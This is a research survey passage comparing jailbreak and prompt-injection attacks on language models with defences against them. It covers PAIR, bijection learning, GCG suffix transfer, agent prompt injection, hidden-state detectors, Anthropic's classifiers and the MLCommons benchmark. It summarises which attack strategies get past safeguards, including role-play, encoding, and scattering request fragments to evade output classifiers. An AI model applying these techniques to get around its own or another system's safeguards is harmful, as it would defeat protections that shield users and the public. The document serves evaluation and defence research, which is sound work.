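An attack's developers usually choose its settings and report the ones that work best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argued in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026) that papers should report results for the whole range of settings tried. They tested PAIR in nine configurations, combining three instruction templates with one to three rounds of revision. They also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Each test used the same 100 HarmBench requests.

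| Attack and model | Best configuration | Average configuration | Requests that worked in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

A reported success rate of 81% for bijection learning on Mistral would be about five times its average. It would also understate the danger from an attacker who tries every configuration, since each of the 100 requests worked in at least one. Maple and colleagues propose reporting both the last column and the gap between the best and average rates, as a fraction of the best rate. On Mistral, that gap is $(69 - 39.7)/69$, or 0.42, for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning.

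The average depends on which configurations the researchers include, so adding a dozen ineffective ones would widen the gap between average and coverage without changing the attack. Coverage rises with the number of attempts, so trying 36 configurations raises it even if they are all alike. A fair test of whether different configurations break different requests would compare their combined coverage with that of the best configuration repeated 36 times.

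### Requests that aren't harmful, and models that aren't alike

Some lists of "harmful" requests include ones that a model has no reason to refuse. In the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused, the adult-content category includes requests for tips on using dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Without a jailbreak, requests from this list succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model.

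Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so an attack that works on this subject gets credit 24 times. Other lists contain questions nobody could answer, such as whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms given. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept 313 distinct requests that leading models refused and that a moderately capable model could answer.

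Success rates can vary greatly between lists of requests, even when all the requests are clearly harmful. Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks on HarmBench and on a new list that they designed to overlap with it as little as possible. Against DeepSeek-V3, GPTFuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates, succeeded 88.5% of the time on HarmBench and 12% on the new list. Against Qwen2.5-Max, the LLM-Adaptive attack went from 0% on HarmBench to 74% on the new list. The wording of the requests seems unlikely to explain all of these differences, and the paper gives no other reason.

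A public list can also end up in a model's training data. When Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench, the average attack success rate fell by about 28 percentage points on HarmBench and 26 on the new list. The benefit carried over to new requests, so a model trained on a benchmark may really be safer, but its score can't be compared directly with that of a model that wasn't trained on it.

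The choice of target models can matter more than any of this. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a hand-written template with a searched suffix, succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Its average was 58%, far from its success rate on any of the ten. Replacing two or three of the models could move that average by 20 points or more.

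### Consistency, transfer and cost

In *SoK* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Xu and colleagues review 13 attacks and five defences and try to replace the single success rate with several measures. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they examined, 20 measured attacks by success rate alone.

For each attack, the researchers also measured how well it transferred to other models, how many tokens and how much time it used, and how consistently it worked when repeated. The table shows eight of the 13 attacks. Lower consistency scores are meant to be better.

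| Attack | Average success | Success after transfer | Tokens per request | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.3% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 30.6% | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 18.0% | 889 | 0.06 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 7.8% | 15,959 | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| Persuasive prompts | 48.6% | 35.8% | 13,790 | 0.20 |
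| Best-of-N (random small edits) | 18.1% | 4.1% | 28,781 | 0.16 |

ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside another task, has the highest success rate but the worst consistency score. LLM-Adaptive leads on transfer and consistency but uses about 78 times as many tokens as ReNeLLM. GPTFuzzer succeeds about half the time on average, but its prompts rarely work on models other than the one they were built on. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed code template, succeeds nearly as often as LLM-Adaptive and uses about a five-hundredth as many tokens. The best attack depends on whether the attacker has one target or many, and on whether they have to pay for the tokens.

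The consistency score is the standard deviation of the results when an attack tries the same request ten times. Most of the published values match $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of tries that worked, so the score is 0 both for an attack that always works and for one that never does. Best-of-N appears much more consistent than ReNeLLM partly because it fails so often.

Another measure shows how widely an attack's success is spread across models. It squares each model's share of the attack's total success and adds up the squares. With ten models, an attack that worked equally well on all ten would score 0.10, and one that worked equally well on six and never on the rest would score 0.17. CodeAttacker scores 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive 0.16, so LLM-Adaptive's success is less evenly spread, a difference that the average of 58% does not show.

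The review also compares the hidden states of successful and failed prompts. For most attacks, the two differ most in the final layers.

A defence's score, like an attack's, depends on the attack and the model used in the test. Xu and colleagues rated defences by how many successful attacks they stopped, how much overhead they added and whether they harmed ordinary answers. A filter that reads the model's hidden states stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. It stopped less than half for ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, and for an attack that translates the request. A safety reminder in the system prompt added almost no overhead and stopped between 62% and 100% of successful attempts on Llama-3-8B, but between 0% and 78% on Mistral-7B. A method that rewrites the model's replies took about 30 seconds and made some ordinary answers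 worse.

The review catalogues 34 attacks, nearly all from 2023 or later, and its broadest finding is that most still rely heavily on strategies that people designed. A language model may reword the request, but a person has decided to turn it into a coding exercise, a story or a conversation that escalates slowly. Xu and colleagues see this as a drawback because such prompts reuse fixed patterns that defenders can learn to recognise. Search methods avoid some of this problem but require much more computation.

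The attacks at the top of the table also depend on human design. ReNeLLM follows a strategy that people wrote, and even LLM-Adaptive starts from a hand-written template. Xu and colleagues didn't test GCG or any other attack that relies on a searched suffix alone, so their ranking can't show how well search works without a human idea.

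## Closed and defended models

Companies that sell access to the largest chat models usually keep the weights private, so an attacker has to transfer a prompt from an open model or search for one using only the closed model's replies. Many services also run separate safeguards around the model, which the prompt must also get past.

### GCG's transfer results

In their original 2023 tests, GCG's developers ran the search on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried the resulting suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests.

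| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, which is why GPT-3.5's rate is nearly twice its rate with a single suffix. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt. Still, a single suffix worked far more often than a plain request on every model except Claude 2. On GPT-3.5, the quick rewording by hand described earlier turned nearly all of the remaining failures into successes.

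GCG's developers suspected that the GPT-3.5 results made the attack look more transferable than it was, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Copying can't fully explain the transfer, though, because a single suffix also worked on more than a third of requests to Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Filtering may have helped protect Claude 2, since its chat website appeared to screen prompts before they reached the model, although its API did not.

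Longer searches didn't always help. Success on closed models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving slowly on the open models. The later changes apparently helped only against the models used in the search.

### When suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models as targets. They ran GCG on the same kinds of source models, three times for each combination, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the plain request. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

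The models that resisted had gone through preference training. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to attack, even when they seemed safe. For instance, Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on the chat version's replies. On five sets of plain harmful requests, it gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time on average. Yet Meade and colleagues found that models trained by imitation were highly susceptible to suffixes. Vicuna was trained this way, so an attack's success on Vicuna is weak evidence of how it will do on a model with stronger training.

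Some of the failures may have come from the search, since even suffixes that the researchers optimised directly on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average. Their judge, Llama Guard, may also have missed some successes, since it did badly in one of the comparisons described earlier and they gave it at most 64 tokens of each reply. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

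Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, investigated why some suffixes transfer and others don't. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model. Similarity between the original and new requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success.

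The refusal direction was a better guide. Let $\hat r$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let $h(x)$ and $h(x,s)$ be the hidden states for a request without and with a suffix. The suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\text{push} = \hat r^{\top}h(x) - \hat r^{\top}h(x,s).$$

In the earlier example, the refusal direction $\hat r$ was (0.6, 0.8), and a request with the state (5, 5) had a component of 7 along it. If a suffix moves the state to (2, 3), the component falls to 3.6, which is a push of 3.4. The state also moves 1.2 at right angles to $\hat r$.

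Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that started with a weaker refusal signal were easier to break. Sideways movement mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. This makes it less surprising that GCG's shared suffix for Llama 2 did better than suffixes made for single requests.

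Suffixes also transferred unevenly between models. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B, the less resistant model, than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. Ball and colleagues tested no closed models, and an attacker without access to a closed model's hidden states couldn't measure a suffix's push on it.

### Tests on models from 2025

The clearest recent measurements of transfer come from prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to hide instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent reads. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction, such as sending an unauthorised email, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of a reply.

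The attacks were built on Qwen3-4B and tried on seven other models. Some were designed for one task, while others were meant to work on many.

| Target | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

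Attacks often carried over to much larger models in the same family but rarely to other companies' models. Hofer and colleagues kept only attacks that worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, so an unselected batch would probably do worse. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the hidden instruction may ask for something a model would readily do for its user, so the barrier to transfer may not be the same as for harmful requests.

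Attacking GPT-5 directly worked slightly better. A version of TAP, which uses a language model as the attacker, needed only GPT-5's responses and succeeded about 5% of the time. Its best variant worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for GCG, and took less than half as long per single-task run. In a smaller test on that model, replacing GCG's gradient with random suggestions did not lower its success rate, which was about 33% with random suggestions and 25% with the gradient. So access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage on these tasks.

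The description of an interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, published on 24 September 2026, suggests otherwise. It mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". But it names no models and gives no success rates, so it is much weaker evidence than these tests. It also doesn't specify whether the jailbreaks were gibberish or prose. Transfer would be less surprising if they were prose, given how well translated suffixes and AGILE's rephrased requests transferred.

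### Training against attacks

A developer can train a model on jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. With a fixed collection of attacks, this still only improves an average. A stronger form, adversarial training, looks for new attacks on the model while it is learning. If $L_\theta$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of attacks the search can find, the aim is

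$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} L_\theta\big(T(x)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is taken at the strongest attack on the current model. As the weights change, old attacks stop working and training has to search for new ones. The method protected image classifiers, but only against the kinds of attack in $\mathcal{T}$. Language models have a similar problem. In the LatentBreak tests, R2D2's training stopped GCG but not PAIR.

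Circuit breakers act on the model's hidden states. During training, the developer changes the states that arise with harmful content so that they no longer lead to a useful answer, while keeping the states for harmless content close to what they were. The defence therefore depends less on recognising a particular wording, and it can interrupt a harmful answer that the model has already started.

### Defences that read hidden states

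Only the developer of a closed model can read its hidden states, so research on refusal directions may help the model's defenders more than its attackers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built a detector around a limit on what suffixes can do. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at token $i$ depends only on the tokens up to that point:

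$$h_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the hidden states the model has already computed for the request. GCG can weaken refusal at the end of the prompt, but the request's hidden states may still contain signs of harm.

To find which hidden states lead a model to refuse, Hu and colleagues compared 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as the same question about a bomb and about a cake. They copied hidden states from the harmful request into the harmless one and checked whether the model now refused. Apart from the harmful word itself, the strongest effect came from the tokens immediately after it, in the middle layers. The end of the prompt, where most earlier studies had looked, had a weaker effect.

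Their detector caught more than 85% of GCG attacks and more than 97% of AutoDAN attacks on several open models, without training on either. They set it to flag 10% of the prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but look dangerous. It should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, though 10% is a high rate for people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. The left-to-right argument also doesn't explain the AutoDAN result. AutoDAN can put text before the request, and that text can change every state that follows, so detection depends on the model still showing recognisable signs of harm.

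Other methods use internal signals to interfere with the answer. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, identified the layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts differed most and skipped them while the model ran. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. They tested it on an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-trained model with its safety mechanisms removed or disabled, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't inflate the result. Disrupting 6% of harmless prompts would be unacceptable for a popular service, and it isn't clear how much the method would add to a model that already refuses harmful requests.

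*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the most recent of these defences. It measures the entropy of the model's attention, scaled so that 0 means all attention goes to one token and 1 means it is spread evenly. If attention becomes more diffuse during the answer than it was during the prompt, and stays that way, TERM weakens one layer's changes to the hidden states and can even reverse them. Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on three main models, and the average defence rates included 97.0% and 98.4%. The method needs no refusal direction, so it doesn't rely on every jailbreak affecting the same one.

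### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and put other models around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version of this defence, which used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model produced it. The "constitution" is a written description of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic used it to generate artificial training examples, so the company could cover a new threat by changing the description and generating more. The output classifier can stop many GCG attacks because it can detect a recognisably harmful answer however strange the prompt was.

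This first system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its successor. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without seeing the prompt.

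These attacks made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49.0% under another. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's performance less.

Anthropic's next design used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. The company paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

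| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The rate of vulnerabilities found per attempt roughly halved, although the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. Red-teamers also took longer to find attacks that got answers to all eight questions at the required level. They found four on the old system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

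The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, so it can afford to be suspicious, since its mistakes don't immediately lead to refusals. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one a third of a unit, the average cost is

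$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

Together with newer models and other improvements, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Nobody in the paid programme found a single attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

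The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to hidden states the chat model has already computed:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(w^{\top}h_t + b\big).$$

Here $h_t$ contains the hidden state at token $t$ from one or more layers, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A result of 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. During training, the researchers average the results over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful. If the probe flags a conversation, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two seem to detect different things, so together they do better than either alone.

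This version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 in every million exchanges, compared with 3,800 for the first system. It also used less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. If the original overhead of 23% is a fair starting point, the new overhead would be about 23 × 1.5 / 40, or just under 1%. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody had found an attack that consistently got highly detailed answers to all eight questions.

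These are Anthropic's own results, and they cover only the most dangerous subjects, so a model behind these classifiers might still write a scam email. The results are still good evidence that a developer can make certain jailbreaks much harder to find without refusing many ordinary users.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers often test a new defence on old attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to use them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted attacks to 12 published defences. Some attacks were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes, and people wrote the others. Each automated attack generated prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempt.

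Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows nine of them.

| Defence | How it works | Threat | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful hidden states | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
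| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Prompt injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The result for circuit breakers is the most relevant to attacks guided by hidden states. LatentBreak had succeeded on less than a quarter of requests to models with this defence. An attack that learned from scored replies reached 100%, although it was probably allowed much more computation. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much computation that would take.

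They also found that gradient attacks on text were still unreliable, and generally recommended methods that work with whole prompts. The gradient attack did reach a 96% success rate against RPO, but the reinforcement-learning attack did slightly better.

The detector results don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues didn't test. Three of the four detectors were small models trained on known attacks and harmless prompts. The search also received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide. Many successful injections looked like ordinary instructions, so a stricter detector would have flagged more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

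An online competition with more than 500 participants provided the comparison with people. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the participants collectively broke every case, and the fixed attacks from earlier tests broke none. A case counted as broken if any participant solved it, so the 100% benefits from many attempts, as do the best-of-several rates in other papers. It doesn't show how a typical participant compared with the search. The collective result may still matter more to a developer, because one person can find an attack and share it with everyone.

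Human attackers also succeeded with only limited information and feedback about the systems they were attacking, a further advantage that the success rates don't capture. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell them how the defences work.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models using only prompts and replies, as someone attacking a closed model would have to. They chose the models by a fixed procedure based mainly on download numbers, which leaves less room to pick easy targets.

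The benchmark starts with 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories. Each model receives every prompt both unmodified and with known jailbreaks applied. MLCommons defines the resilience gap as the unsafe-response rate under attack minus the rate for the unmodified prompts. The attacks come from published research, practitioners and other contributors, and MLCommons keeps the exact set secret so that developers can't train for it. It tested 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly.

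The judge gives two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives useful help. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. A reply can therefore count as unsafe without helping the attacker, which is a broader standard than StrongREJECT's.

Overall, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Attacks had the largest effect in categories where models were normally safe.

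| Category | Plain prompts | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average gives each model equal weight, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of these, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain prompts.

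The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason, as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 apparently did. They may also have failed to follow the altered prompts, or the judge may have misclassified their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

The judge's errors are a serious problem. On a set of 859 replies with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These replies must have been harder to judge than the rest of the benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark results.

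MLCommons kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models in an earlier test, and preferred those that most of the other models had handled safely. The 11.08% therefore does not estimate how often these models respond unsafely to harmful requests in general. The developers had also used one of the three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose attack settings and generate some of the prompts, which could have exaggerated that model's gap.

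Attacks that gave the model an apparently legitimate reason or format for answering worked much better than those that changed the request's text or encoding. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format produced them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, small changes to the text and direct commands to ignore the rules each produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely above the overall rate for plain prompts.

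Some of the low scores for encoding may occur because the model cannot read the encoded request, as with GPT-3.5 and Base64. A more capable model can read it, but its developer may have trained it to refuse requests in that form. An average over large and small models combines these two failures, so the ranking could change with a different set of models.
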